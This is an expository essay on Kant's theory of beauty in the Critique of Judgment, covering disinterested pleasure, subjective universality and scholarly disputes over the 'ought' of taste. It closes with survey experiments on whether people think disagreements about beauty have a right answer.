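# Kant on beauty: how a judgment based on feeling can claim everyone's agreement

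## Three kinds of pleasure: the agreeable, the good and the beautiful

Immanuel Kant set out his theory of beauty in the *Critique of Judgment* (Berlin, 1790), the last of his three Critiques. The *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) deals with what people can know, and the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with morality. J. H. Bernard, in the introduction to his translation, *Kant's Critique of Judgement* (1914), explains that Kant wrote a third because the first two had not properly accounted for the feelings of pleasure and pain. The first half of the book covers the beautiful and the sublime, and the second half covers purposes in nature.

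When someone looks at a particular rose or house, takes pleasure in it and calls it beautiful, they make what Kant calls a judgment of taste. He wanted to know what a person claims in making such a judgment and what entitles them to claim it. He was not trying to improve his readers' taste. In the Preface to *The Critique of Judgement* (James Creed Meredith's translation), he remarks that people will go on cultivating their taste without such inquiries, as they always have.

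Kant inherited two main accounts of taste and accepted neither. On one, held by Francis Hutcheson, Edmund Burke and David Hume, a judgment of taste expresses a feeling. Jean-Baptiste Dubos, a French critic with similar views, wrote in a 1719 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) that nobody uses geometry to decide whether a ragout is good. People taste it, and Dubos thought something similar holds for poems and pictures. Burke even proposed a bodily mechanism, in which beauty relaxes the solid parts of the body. Hume held that a person may have to reason a good deal before a work of art can produce the proper sentiment, but for him the verdict itself is still the sentiment. Although Kant respected this work as psychology, he objected that a description of how people do respond cannot show what anyone has a right to claim.

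The German rationalists, chiefly Alexander Baumgarten and his pupil Georg Friedrich Meier, treated taste as a kind of knowledge. Baumgarten defined beauty as perfection perceived through the senses. On this view, someone who finds a vase beautiful perceives that it is as a vase ought to be, but perceives this confusedly, all at once and without being able to explain what makes it so. Beauty is then a property of the vase, and the pleasure is a sign that someone has noticed it. Kant agreed with Hume that a judgment of beauty rests on feeling, and with Baumgarten that it claims more than a report of a feeling does. Most of the difficulty of his theory comes from combining these two positions.

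### Aesthetic judgments, concepts and two ways of judging

Kant took the word "aesthetic" from Baumgarten, who was using it by 1735, but gave it his own sense. In §1 he calls a judgment aesthetic when it is based on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure in the person who judges. His example in §3 is a green meadow. Saying that the meadow is green tells other people something about it. The pleasure that the green gives is also a response to the meadow, but it adds nothing to anyone's knowledge of it, even the speaker's. A visitor can make either kind of judgment about the same building, saying that it has forty windows along the front or that it is beautiful.

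Kant immediately uses the point against the rationalists. Taking in a regular, well-planned building "whether in a clear or a confused way", he writes, is quite different from being conscious of pleasure in it. If he is right, Baumgarten's account fails at the first step, because confused knowledge is still knowledge and not yet pleasure. A rationalist could answer that the pleasure is just how confused knowledge feels to the person who has it. Kant does not argue against this answer in §1, and he takes up perfection properly only in §15.

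Kant also uses "aesthetic" more broadly than most people now, who would keep the term for beauty, elegance and the like. For him, "This wine is pleasant" is an aesthetic judgment, since it too rests on feeling. So an aesthetic judgment is not necessarily a judgment of taste.

For Kant, a concept is a rule that settles which things fall under a general term. A floor tile falls under the concept *square* if it has four equal sides and four right angles, and two people who disagree about a tile can measure it. In part IV of his Introduction, Kant describes judgment as the ability to think of a particular thing as falling under something general, and he points out that a person may start from either the general or the particular. Someone who picks the corkscrews out of a kitchen drawer already has the concept of a corkscrew and only has to decide whether each object fits it. Kant calls this determining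 judgment ("determinant" in Bernard's translation). In reflecting judgment, a person has the things but not yet the concept. For example, a family might find five steel gadgets that none of them can name in a grandparent's drawer, and compare them to see what they have in common and what to call them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, one of several large tasks Kant gives reflecting judgment is sorting natural things into species and genera.

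Kant also counts judgments of beauty as reflecting judgments, though they are an odd case. While the person with the gadgets hopes to end up with a name, someone who finds a thing beautiful keeps attending to it without arriving at a concept, and loses nothing by not having one. Kant explains this state as a free play of imagination and understanding.

### The palace

In §2, Kant separates the pleasure of beauty from the other pleasures that things can give by imagining that someone asks him whether he finds a palace beautiful. He might reply that he does not care for things made only to be stared at. He might answer like the Iroquois leader who liked nothing in Paris better than the cook-shops. He might scold the great, as Rousseau would, for wasting the people's sweat on luxuries. Or he might reflect that, alone for good on a desert island with a comfortable hut, he would not bother to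 wish such a building into existence.

Kant grants all these replies but says that none of them answers the question, which was whether the mere sight of the palace pleases. The replies are about whether the palace is worth having or whether it should exist.

He builds his definition on that difference. An interest, in his vocabulary, is satisfaction in the existence of an object, and it always involves desire. A pleasure is disinterested when it depends neither on wanting the object nor on the object's existing. The word does not mean "bored", since a person can be absorbed in the look of a palace while having no stake in it. It also means more than "unselfish", which is roughly how Hutcheson and other British moralists had used it. For Kant, even a good person's pleasure in a just act is interested, because that person wants the act to be done. Bernard notes that Moses Mendelssohn had already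 remarked that beauty pleases people who neither own the beautiful thing nor wish to use it, but Kant's condition covers more than ownership.

Nick Riggle (2016), in *On the Interest in Beauty and Disinterest*, finds two conditions for disinterested pleasure in Kant's §2. The negative condition is that the pleasure is not due to the way the thing serves one's desires, needs or projects. The positive condition is that the pleasure is due to sympathetic attention to the thing for its own sake. Kant relies mostly on the negative condition in the sections that follow, where he compares the beautiful with the agreeable and the good.

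### One bowl of fruit, three verdicts

Suppose a bowl of peaches and grapes stands on a table, and the same person passes it three times in a day.

In the morning she is hungry, eats a peach and says that it is delicious. Kant calls what pleases in this way the agreeable, which Bernard translates as "the pleasant". Her pleasure depends on her senses, her appetite and there being a real peach. Vandenabeele (2012) writes that for Kant the mere appearance of agreeableness is not enough to give this pleasure. If the peach turns out to be wax, her pleasure ends when she bites into it. The agreeable also awakens a desire for more things of the same kind (§3), so Kant says that it "gratifies" rather than merely pleases. Sights and sounds can be agreeable just as tastes can. Kant's examples in §7 include a fondness for violet and a preference for wind instruments over strings, so if she likes the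 peaches simply because yellow cheers her up, that is also pleasure in the agreeable.

A woman planning lunch for a convalescent friend judges that the fruit is good. Her judgment needs a concept, because she has to know what the fruit is supposed to do, in this case nourish someone with a weak stomach, before she can say whether it does. Kant calls such things useful, or good for something, and distinguishes them from what is good in itself, above all morally good conduct. Both kinds of good involve an interest because, as he says in §4, willing something is the same as taking satisfaction in its existence. Something agreeable can easily fail to be good, as when a diner enjoys a highly spiced dish but condemns it by reason because of its after-effects.

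In the evening, neither hungry nor busy, she notices how the grapes spill over the rim against the round peaches, and she calls the bowl of fruit beautiful. She can do so without wanting to eat anything or having any view about what a bowl of fruit is for. Kant's examples in §4 are flowers and the free, interlacing outlines that decorators call foliage, which mean nothing and depend on no definite concept, "and yet they please". Wax fruit would have spoiled her breakfast and lunch, but it would not spoil this pleasure, provided it looked the same.

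Kant summarizes the differences in §5. The agreeable appeals to inclination, the good commands respect, and the beautiful receives what he calls favour, the only one of the three he considers free. Hunger pushes a person towards the peach and duty binds her to help her friend, but nothing compels her to like the look of the bowl. Kant also says that animals without reason can enjoy the agreeable, that the good concerns every rational being, including any without bodies, and that beauty is only for human beings, who are both animal and rational.

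In practice, the three pleasures come mixed. A hungry guest who praises a bowl may be pleased by the peaches in it, and Kant says we can tell who has taste only after people have eaten. For him, a judgment of beauty mixed with the least interest is partial and not a pure judgment of taste. He also admits in §39 that people mistake charm for beauty. So a person may sincerely but wrongly believe that her pleasure is disinterested, and §§1–5 give her no test beyond asking herself what the pleasure depends on.

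The list may also be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) distinguishes Kant's claim that pleasure in the beautiful is disinterested from his claim that no other pleasure is. The second claim requires that the agreeable and the good cover every kind of interest, and that every pleasure outside them be a pleasure in beauty. Riggle mentions the calm that people find in attending to the rise and fall of their breath. That calm seems to meet both of his conditions, though he is unsure whether it is aesthetic at all. This casts some doubt on the second claim, but Kant can give it up and keep the first.

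### But people do care whether beautiful things exist

The obvious objection to the first claim is that people don't seem to behave that way. People who find a cathedral beautiful are distressed when it burns and pay to have it rebuilt, so it is hard to call them indifferent to its existence.

The reply distinguishes what a pleasure rests on from what follows it. A visitor may first enjoy the sight of the cathedral, with no thought of keeping it, and then want it to survive because she has enjoyed it. Her wish results from the pleasure and is not part of its ground. Kant allows for such wishes in §§41 and 42, where he says that an interest can join a judgment of taste once the judgment has been made. One source of this interest is society, since people like to share their pleasures; he thinks that a man alone on a desert island would decorate neither his hut nor himself. Another is a moral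 interest in nature. Someone who loves a wild flower is glad that it exists, even if it does him some harm. If he learns that a trickster has planted artificial ones, he loses that gladness, though the judgment of taste about how they look can remain without it.

Kant's own position is stricter than the reply needs to be. In a note to §2 he says that judgments of taste do not in themselves establish any interest, so the wish for the cathedral to survive must always come from something else, such as sociability or moral feeling. This is the weaker part of his view. Someone who finds a tune beautiful commonly wants to hear it again, and it seems strained to attribute that wish to her love of company or her moral character. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on aesthetic judgment leaves open whether the pleasure can produce a desire, but finds it much more plausible that the pleasure is not grounded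 in one. Kant's next step requires only the more plausible claim, because he goes on to argue that a pleasure that owes nothing to a person's private wants is not private in the way that a liking for peaches is.

Friedrich Nietzsche objected that separating pleasure in beauty from the passions and peculiarities of the person who feels it is neither realistic nor desirable. If he thought Kant wanted spectators to be lukewarm, he was mistaken, since the indifference in §2 is only to whether the thing exists, and a person can be indifferent to that while delighting in the sight of it. He may still be right that what people find beautiful depends on their individual peculiarities, and nothing in §§1–5 rules that out.

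The woman who calls the bowl beautiful judges by her own feeling alone, without any concept of what fruit ought to look like. Yet according to Kant, she speaks for everyone when she says "it is beautiful", whereas in the morning she would have said "I like it".

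## Subjective universality: speaking for everyone from one's own feeling

In §7 Kant imagines a man who says that Canary wine is pleasant. When someone reminds him that he ought to say it is pleasant *to him*, he is quite content with the correction, because he was only reporting his own liking. The same holds for what pleases the eye or the ear. If two people disagree about whether the colour violet is pleasant, Kant thinks it would be folly for either to call the other mistaken.

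Suppose a man who prides himself on his taste defends his opinion of a house, a coat, a concert or a poem by saying that it is "beautiful for me". Kant finds this laughable. If the man means only that it pleases him, he should not call it beautiful. Many things charm people and nobody minds, but a person who calls something beautiful judges "not merely for himself, but for every one". According to §8, this claim to speak for everyone is so essential to calling something beautiful that without it nobody would ever have thought of using the word. People would have counted everything that pleased them without a concept as merely pleasant.

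Many people would deny that they claim everyone's agreement, and would say that beauty is a matter of opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on aesthetic judgment mentions work by Cova and Pain (2012), who asked people directly about correctness in such judgments and used the answers to question whether people aim at correctness at all. The entry replies that people often describe their own practice badly. Beginners in moral philosophy, for instance, will declare that no moral view is better than any other, and then condemn anyone who disagrees. Similarly, people who profess scepticism about beauty usually go on to treat some verdicts on music or household objects as better than others. This is a fair reply, but if people's statements about their verdicts don't count, Kant's claim has to rest on how they behave when they argue about particular things, which is harder to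 interpret. Someone who argues hotly for a film may be claiming that it is beautiful for everyone, or may only want others to like it too.

### One rose, every judge

Kant calls the universality the speaker claims "subjective universality", and in §8 he contrasts it with objective universality. A judgment is objectively universal when it holds for everything that falls under a certain concept. "Squares have equal diagonals" is about every square, so it also holds for everyone who recognises something as a square. A subjectively universal judgment isn't based on a concept in this way. It is about a single thing, but the speaker extends it to "the whole sphere of judging persons". Kant adds that we can't infer in the other direction, from all people to all things of a kind. If a verdict on one vase holds for everyone, nothing follows about any other vase.

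The logic of Kant's day classified judgments by quantity, according to whether they were about all things of a kind, some of them, or a single one. Every judgment of taste is singular in this sense, because the judge has to bring the thing itself before her own feeling, and she can only do that with one thing at a time. "This rose is red" is also singular, and whoever says it also expects everyone to agree. But that person puts the rose under a concept that other people have and can apply for themselves, whereas someone who calls the rose beautiful has, on Kant's account, only her pleasure to go on.

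Kant uses the example of a rose. When someone looking at a rose says "This rose is beautiful", she makes a judgment of taste. "This rose is pleasant to smell" is also about one flower and also rests on feeling, but it is a judgment of sense, which the speaker makes for herself alone. Someone who has found one rose after another beautiful may compare these verdicts and conclude that roses in general are beautiful. Kant calls this conclusion a logical judgment based on an aesthetic one. Like "roses in general have thorns", it is about a kind of flower, and a person can believe it without looking at one.

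A gardener who orders a new variety from a catalogue may rely on this generalisation. She expects the rose to be beautiful and is probably right, but she has not yet judged it. If the flower turns out to be dull and ragged, the generalisation gives her no reason to call it beautiful. Kant writes that "We wish to submit the Object to our own eyes", as if the pleasure depended on sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry warns against taking this too strictly, since people do sometimes make judgments of taste by induction or on authority, and these judgments rest indirectly on somebody's actual response. Kant can accept most of this. He denies only that the gardener's expectation is the same sort of judgment as the one she makes when the bush flowers.

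### The host who pleases everyone

People often agree about what is agreeable, and they even speak of taste in such matters. Kant's example in §7 is a host who knows how to entertain his guests with pleasures for all the senses, so that every one of them is pleased. We say that he has taste. But he has learned from experience what people tend to like, and the rules he follows are only general, as all rules drawn from experience are. They hold for the most part and for people of a familiar sort. The judgment that something is beautiful claims to hold for everyone without exception, which is what Kant means by "universal". (Bernard's wording can mislead here: "general validity" in §8 means validity for every person, which is exactly what the "only general" rules of §7 lack.)

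Even if the host served a dish that every person alive happened to like, he would not reach the universality that a judgment of beauty claims. His success would still be a fact about how people have responded so far, and a child born next year who disliked the dish would not be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry explains the difference in terms of who can be wrong. There are real experts on food, but their expertise is in what will please a certain kind of palate. Too much salt is a mistake because it swamps the flavours that most people enjoy, and most people can't be wrong to enjoy them, whereas the majority can be wrong about beauty.

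One of Kant's own examples makes the same point more strongly, though he uses it for another purpose. In §4 he says that health is immediately pleasant to everyone who has it, at least as the absence of bodily pain. Yet nobody concludes that health is beautiful, so even universal agreement doesn't make an agreeable thing beautiful. In §8 Kant finds it odd that people agree very widely about some pleasures of the senses without asking one another to agree, yet ask for everyone's agreement about beauty even though others often refuse it.

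The dish may not belong on the agreeable side. A serious cook might say that she tastes with attention, notices how the sourness sets off the fat, and expects any attentive eater to find the dish as good as she does. If she really demands everyone's agreement, then by the test in §8 she is at least trying to make a judgment of taste. The definition of subjective universality does not exclude food. Kant excludes it because he also holds that the pleasure of eating comes from sensation and from wanting the food. A reader who doubts this can keep the definition and count some dishes as beautiful.

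A sunset that everyone likes is a harder case, because everyone on the beach will probably call it beautiful, and the word doesn't settle the matter. Kant complains in §14 that most people call a mere colour beautiful, such as the green of a lawn, when the pleasure in it is only one of sensation and the colour deserves only to be called pleasant. He also says that we can't assume a colour is the same sensation in everyone. He makes an exception for colours in so far as they are pure, because he counts purity as a matter of form. One person on the beach may be enjoying the glow of the orange, and another the way the long bands of cloud narrow towards the horizon. On Kant's view, only the second is clearly in a position to speak for everyone, even though both call the sunset beautiful and nobody disagrees with either. Like the person with the roses, someone who says that sunsets are always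 beautiful is making a generalisation, in this case about a kind of event.

### The universal voice

In §8, Kant says that when we call a thing beautiful, we believe that we speak with a "universal voice". He adds that the person who judges only imputes agreement to everyone, rather than postulating it.

In this passage, to postulate agreement is to assert it as something the speaker can support with reasons, which only a logically universal judgment allows. A geometry teacher who says that the diagonals of a square are equal can prove it, and a pupil who follows the proof has to accept the result. Someone who says that a rose is beautiful has no such proof. She attributes the pleasure she feels to other people as well, and looks for confirmation in their assent, which they can give only by looking at the rose and feeling it too. According to Kant, she postulates only the universal voice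 itself, that is, the possibility of a judgment that rests on feeling and yet holds for everyone.

Kant also calls the universal voice "only an Idea", his word for a notion to which nothing in experience fully corresponds. No survey could record this voice, and a person who calls something beautiful isn't predicting the result of one. In §7 Kant says that she demands agreement from others, and that she doesn't base this demand on their having agreed with her several times before. His readers still dispute what sort of demand this is.

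If Ruth finds a poem beautiful and Daniel finds it lifeless, each supposes that the other is wrong, whereas both could be right if they disagreed about the taste of Canary wine. Kant says that people in such a quarrel don't dispute that a judgment can claim everyone's agreement, but can't agree on who has made that claim correctly in the particular case. Daniel's dissent doesn't refute Ruth, and neither would a hundred more dissenters, because she never said that people would in fact agree. But either of them could still be mistaken. Ruth may love the poem because a friend read it at her wedding, and Daniel may dislike it because a teacher made him learn it by heart.

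Ruth can therefore be wrong about her own verdict. For Kant, her use of the word "beautiful" makes it clear that she means to make a judgment of taste, but it is less clear whether she has succeeded. He says that she can be certain of this for herself by being conscious of having set aside everything agreeable or good, but he adds in the same sentence that people often fail to do this and so judge wrongly. These two remarks are hard to reconcile. Palmer (2008), in *A Universality Not Based on Concepts*, reports the reading of Henry Allison, an American Kant scholar. Allison compares the case with Kant's ethics, where a person can never be sure that she acted from duty alone, without any inclination. In the same way, Ruth can be sure that she has made a judgment of taste but not that it is a pure one. Fernández, in *The Analogical 'Ought' of Taste*, concludes that her claim to other people's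 agreement is then as uncertain as her belief that her pleasure is free of interest.

§§6–8 explain why Ruth and Daniel's disagreement is a quarrel, when a difference over wine is not, but don't give them a way to settle it.

### From a pleasure without interest to a pleasure for everyone

Kant still has to say why a person who judges by her own feeling should suppose that it has anything to do with anyone else. His first answer comes in §6, where he tries to derive the universality of the judgment from the disinterestedness of the pleasure. The argument in Kant's text goes roughly like this:

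1. The person is aware that her pleasure in the thing does not depend on any interest.
2. So it does not rest on any inclination of hers, and she feels free in liking the thing.
3. So she can find no private conditions, belonging to her alone, on which the pleasure rests.
4. So she must regard it as resting on something that she can presuppose in everyone else.
5. So she must believe that she has reason to attribute a similar pleasure to everyone.

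He adds that this universality cannot come from concepts, because merely knowing what a thing is doesn't bring pleasure. The one exception is the moral law, but the pleasure there involves an interest. A judgment of beauty therefore claims everyone's agreement without basing that claim on a concept, and Kant calls this subjective universality.

The second step is little more than the definition of "disinterested", but the third has a problem. Suppose a man likes the look of slightly lopsided things. He doesn't collect or need them, and they remind him of nothing. He enjoys the sight of a leaning barn without caring whether the barn exists, just as Kant requires. Yet his pleasure comes from a peculiarity of his own, and he has no reason to expect it in anybody else. Kant writes that such a person "cannot find" a private ground for his pleasure. That may be true, but the ground could still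 be a private quirk that he fails to notice, because to him the barn simply looks beautiful. *Universality Without Normativity* (Harbin 2020) lists a "psychological quirk" alongside interests among the things that can keep someone from making a pure judgment of taste. If quirks and interests are different, ruling out interests does not rule out quirks.

Kant scholars have debated this step using a different example, which Palmer summarises in her notes. Béatrice Longuenesse, siding with Paul Guyer against Allison, points to people who play a game for its own sake and don't care about winning. Their pleasure comes from the activity itself and seems disinterested, but it doesn't entitle them to expect agreement from people who find the game boring. Allison answers that Kant would still find some interest underlying this pleasure. That may be right, but Allison then needs to explain why enjoying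 a game for its own sake involves an interest when enjoying the look of a rose for its own sake does not. Without that explanation, the reply seems to save the inference by changing the meaning of "interest".

Fernández quotes Longuenesse's conclusion that the disinterestedness of a pleasure "is not a sufficient ground" for calling it universal, and objects that disinterestedness is still necessary. If people's desires decided what they found beautiful, their judgments would vary with their desires, and nobody could speak for everyone. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Longuenesse, because a necessary condition may not be sufficient. According to Palmer, Allison notes that anyone who grants that a pleasure is universal and independent of concepts does seem committed to granting that it is disinterested. But Kant's argument in §6 goes the other way, from disinterestedness to universality.

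The fourth step also has a gap. Even if the pleasure doesn't come from anything peculiar to one person, it may come from something she shares with only some people. Listeners who grew up with the same musical scale may enjoy a melody without wanting anything from it, while people who grew up with another scale may get no pleasure from it. The notes on J. M. Bernstein's lectures in Bernstein Tapes' *Kant's Third Critique* describe §6 as a negative argument that convinces no one, because it leaves out sources of attraction that belong to a group. They add that Kant treats a group's taste as if it were private desire on a larger scale. The objection is serious, since much of what people find beautiful does seem to depend on culture and upbringing.

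Kant could close these gaps in two obvious ways. One is to count every personal or local peculiarity, including quirks and musical upbringing, as an interest. The conclusion would then follow much more easily, but hardly anyone could know that the first step was true. A person can ask herself whether she wants the barn, but she cannot find out by reflection whether her liking for its shape is an accident of her nervous system or of where she was born.

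The other way is to say what the pleasure does rest on. In §6, Kant says only that it rests on something the person can presuppose in everyone else. To say what this is, he needs a source of pleasure that every human being who can judge at all must have. He also needs some assurance that it responds to the same object in the same way in different people, because two people may share an ability and still not enjoy the same things when they use it. His candidate, introduced in §9, is the free play of imagination and understanding. Palmer considers it a deep question in the *Critique of Judgment* whether the absence of private conditions is enough by itself or whether people must also share a common standard. She thinks Kant sometimes seems to imply the first and sometimes insists on the second. After the barn and the melody, it is hard to see how the absence of private conditions could be enough.

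Bernstein Tapes suggests a gentler reading, in which Kant never meant §6 as a strict proof, because he goes on to give a positive account of universality. The section's wording gives this some support. Kant says what the person "must believe" about her pleasure and why she will talk as if beauty were a property of the thing, but not that she is right. Two sections later, when he introduces the universal voice, he notes in parentheses that he is not yet asking what it rests on.

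## What the demand for agreement amounts to

Kant returns to the demand for agreement in §§18–22, the last part of his analysis of the judgment of taste, and tries to say what kind of demand it is. He begins with three ways a thing can be connected with pleasure. Anything a person sees or hears might please her. If it is agreeable, it actually does. When she calls it beautiful, she thinks of its connection with pleasure as necessary.

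Kant rules out two kinds of necessity for judgments of beauty, both familiar from his earlier books. If the necessity were theoretical, like that of an eclipse, a person who finds something beautiful could know in advance that everyone will feel the same pleasure. If it were practical, it would come from the moral law, which people can put into words. Nor can she establish it by counting how many people agree. Kant calls the necessity that remains "exemplary", meaning that she treats her own judgment as an example of a universal rule that she cannot state.

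Something similar happens with language. A woman who grew up speaking English hears a visitor say "I am here since Tuesday" and corrects him with "I've been here since Tuesday." She offers her sentence as an example of how people ought to say it, though she may be unable to say what rule he broke. The comparison is imperfect because a grammarian could state the rule for her, whereas Kant thinks that nobody can state a rule for beauty.

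In §19 Kant says that whoever calls a thing beautiful holds that everyone *ought* to approve of it and call it beautiful too. He adds that a person could count on this agreement if they were always sure of having judged the case correctly. In §22 he explicitly distinguishes the claim that everyone ought to agree from a prediction that everyone *will*. He connects the claim with a shared sense for judging by feeling, which he describes as an ideal norm.

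Kant's readers have explained this "ought" in very different ways. Suppose Ruth, who got nowhere with the poem, plays Daniel a song and tells him it is beautiful. He listens to the end and says it does nothing for him. What, if anything, has gone wrong?

### Would Daniel agree, or should he?

Paul Guyer, whose study of Kant's theory of taste appeared in 1979, thinks Ruth is making a kind of prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant's aesthetics, he takes her to claim that everyone would share her pleasure under ideal circumstances. Anthony Savile and Andrew Chignell follow him. If Ruth is right, Daniel's circumstances were not ideal. He may be tired, or the tune may remind him of an advertisement. If nothing like that interfered, her prediction was false, probably because her own pleasure had some private source.

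This fits Guyer's view of the pleasure itself. He thinks Ruth can't tell what kind of pleasure it is from the feeling alone. She has to think about how it came about, rule out sensation and satisfied desire, and conclude that it must have come from the free play of imagination and understanding, which other people are capable of too. If her conclusion is about what caused a feeling, it is natural for her to predict who else will have it.

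The condition in §19 is good evidence for Guyer, since Kant says there that Ruth could count on agreement if she were sure of her own judgment. The "ought" is harder for him to explain, though he can answer part of the difficulty. In §22 Kant denies only that everyone *will* agree in actual circumstances, and a prediction about ideal circumstances doesn't imply that they will. English speakers also use "ought" for what they expect, as in "the train ought to be here by now". But in §7 Kant's speaker blames those who disagree with him and says they lack taste, whereas a failed prediction gives Ruth no reason to blame Daniel.

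Harbin thinks that readers have taken this language of blame too seriously. She agrees with Guyer that the claim to agreement is not normative, meaning that it doesn't tell anyone what they are required to feel, but she doesn't rely on his view that it is a prediction. She argues that in §7 Kant is describing how people ordinarily talk. In the same passage he reports that they speak of beauty as if it were a property of things, which he doesn't accept, so he may also be reporting their demands and rebukes without endorsing them. She also points out that in §38, the core of the Deduction, Kant says that we can expect agreement from everyone and no longer speaks of demanding it.

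Her main argument is about rules. People who reason badly or act wrongly have broken a rule that someone else can show them and that they could have chosen to follow. A woman who admires a clematis has no such rule to show someone who disagrees. She can say that her liking doesn't seem to depend on her preferences or on cultural associations, but she may be mistaken about that. Even if she is right that the flower is beautiful, she may be wrong about which of its features make it so. On Harbin's view, then, Daniel has broken no rule. Ruth may wonder whether he was paying attention, or whether he can tell his private associations from what is in the song, but she won't question his ability to reason, as she might if he kept contradicting himself.

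This may well be right about §7. It works less well for §§19 and 22, where Kant is explaining what kind of necessity he has in mind, not recording how people talk. The argument from rules also assumes that a norm can't bind anyone unless somebody can state it, and Kant seems to deny this when he calls the necessity exemplary. The woman who corrected the visitor was entitled to do so before any grammarian had stated the rule. Harbin herself wants to keep the idea that "we should all judge in the same way in matters of taste", so she rejects only an "ought" as binding as those of logic and morality. Her opponents could reject that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dunn (2020) has challenged her argument, while Feloj (2020) holds a similar view.

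### Duty, or some other "ought"

Kenneth Rogerson reads the "ought" as moral, so that Ruth makes a moral demand on Daniel to appreciate the song. His best evidence comes late in the book. In §40 Kant says that we expect the feeling from everyone as if it were a duty. In §59 he calls the beautiful a symbol of the morally good, and says that it pleases with a claim to everyone's agreement only in this respect.

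Rogerson's reading conflicts with §18, where Kant says that the necessity is not practical. The idea that beauty is a symbol of the good is also not enough to support his reading. Kant's example of a symbol in §59 is a hand mill, which can stand for a despotic state. The two look nothing alike, but, as Harbin explains, people can think of both as grinding down whatever comes into their grasp. Beauty resembles the good in a similar way, because judging either requires people to set aside private wants and take up a standpoint that anyone could share. That resemblance doesn't make a failure of taste a moral failure, any more than the mill's resemblance to a despotic state makes it a government. Harbin also draws on Guyer and Henry Allison to argue that Kant thinks taste can help to prepare people for morality, which it could hardly do if they needed a moral outlook before they could have taste.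 Daniel listened politely to the whole song, and he doesn't seem to have wronged anyone.

A larger group, including Hannah Ginsborg, Miles Rind, Brent Kalar and Allison, thinks the "ought" is genuine but not moral. On this view, something is wrong with Daniel's response to the song, as something was wrong with the visitor's sentence, but he has wronged nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is perhaps the reading closest to Kant's text. That seems right, because §18 rules out a moral law and §22 rules out a mere prediction that everyone will agree. But these readers still have to say what kind of "ought" it is. They might compare it with the "ought" that applies to beliefs. If the song is in a minor key, Daniel ought to believe that it is. But if beauty worked the same way, it would be a feature of the song that Daniel has missed, and Ruth would be applying a concept to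 the song when she called it beautiful, which Kant denies.

Allison connects the "ought" with what a person needs in order to use an ability coherently. Someone who ignores the basic rules of thought is failing to think rather than thinking badly, and Allison hopes to find something similar for the power of judgment. Harbin replies that a person could go through life without noticing anything beautiful and still use that power perfectly well. Daniel can tell an oak from a birch and a fair bill from an unfair one. Allison says that taste rests only indirectly on the conditions of knowledge, which makes his view easier to believe but makes it less clear why the "ought" should bind Daniel.

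Ginsborg looks instead at how people first acquire concepts. A small child groups an oak with a birch before she has the concept of a tree, so she can't be following the rule that the concept would give her. Ginsborg thinks the child must nevertheless take her way of seeing the two as the way anyone ought to see them, because otherwise it would be mere habit and would never lead to a concept. Ginsborg calls this "primitive" normativity. Someone who finds a song beautiful takes the same attitude to her own response, but no concept results. So Ruth can think that Daniel ought to hear the song as she does without having any rule in mind.

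On this reading the "ought" also matters outside taste, which is the reading's main attraction. Harbin objects that Kant never says that people form concepts in this way. She also imagines someone who can't keep private interests out of her judgments of beauty but has no trouble forming concepts. The first objection is serious for a reading of Kant. The second is weaker, since such a person may still take her responses to be appropriate for everyone and often be wrong.

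So far the question has been what Daniel ought to make of the song once he has heard it. Richard Moran and Katalin Makkai suggest that Kant is also drawn to the idea that Daniel ought to hear it. Moran's example is the narrator of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, who makes a vow to some hawthorns. For Makkai, a beautiful thing deserves recognition, so Daniel would have denied the song something if he had refused to listen. This makes sense of a difference between beauty and ordinary facts. Ruth, for example, knows that the song lasts four minutes but doesn't think everyone else ought to find that out.

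Kant's text gives less support to this view, though in §7 his speaker requires others to have taste, not merely to agree with him if they happen to look. The main difficulty is that if the song itself makes the demand, beauty would seem to belong to the song, and Kant says we only talk as if it did. Moran accepts this difficulty and thinks Kant can't consistently endorse the idea. There are also far more beautiful things than anyone has time for, so the demand would have to be looser than an obligation to attend to each of them. Kalar avoids some of the difficulty by separating two demands, a non-moral one to take pleasure in the thing and a moral one to attend to it.

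Reading the demand for agreement as a non-moral "ought" fits §§18–22 best, but Kant doesn't explain there why this "ought" has force. That explanation has to come from his account of free play.

### Asking people

Perhaps there is nothing to explain, because people don't demand everyone's agreement. Cova and Pain tested whether they do in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* (2012). They were mainly interested in realism, the view that beauty is a real property of things. Realists often say that their view matches what ordinary people already believe. Cova and Pain noted that Kant, though not a realist, relies on a similar assumption about ordinary people.

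Thirty people in Paris, with an average age of 22, read fifteen short stories in which two friends from different cultures, Agathe and Ulrich, disagree. In one, they hear a nightingale, and Agathe calls its singing beautiful while Ulrich says that it definitely isn't. Participants could answer that one friend was right and the other wasn't, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that neither was right or wrong, because it makes no sense to speak of correctness here and everyone is entitled to his own opinion. Nine stories were about beauty in art, nature and people. Three were about facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and three were about questions like whether pasta with ketchup is good or silk is pleasant to touch.

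When the friends disagreed about a fact, participants usually said that one friend was right. They rarely said so about beauty, and their answers about beauty did not differ significantly from their answers about food and silk. Another thirty people gave the same pattern of answers about ugliness. In a third experiment, twenty people thought of a work of art they found beautiful and imagined meeting someone who disagreed. Only two said that one party would be right and the other wrong.

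Eighty people in Paris, mostly students, are a small basis for conclusions about everyone. In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) asked 2,392 people in 19 countries much the same question as in the third experiment. Each participant described something they found very beautiful, then imagined someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that one of the two was correct and the other not, while 41% said that both were correct and 52% that neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness. The first answer was the least popular in every region, ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in the Indian and Indonesian samples. People who chose it were also less sure of their answer than the others.

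Cova and colleagues considered an objection to their wording. If Ruth says she finds a painting beautiful and Daniel says he doesn't, both may be telling the truth about themselves. So they gave 214 people in the United States a story about a disagreement, either over whether a distant tower was round or over a painting in a museum. In both stories, the speakers said only what they thought or found. About 70% of people said that one party was correct about the tower, compared with 13% for the painting. When a new group of 103 read "This painting is beautiful" instead of "I find this painting very beautiful", the figure for the painting rose to 23%.

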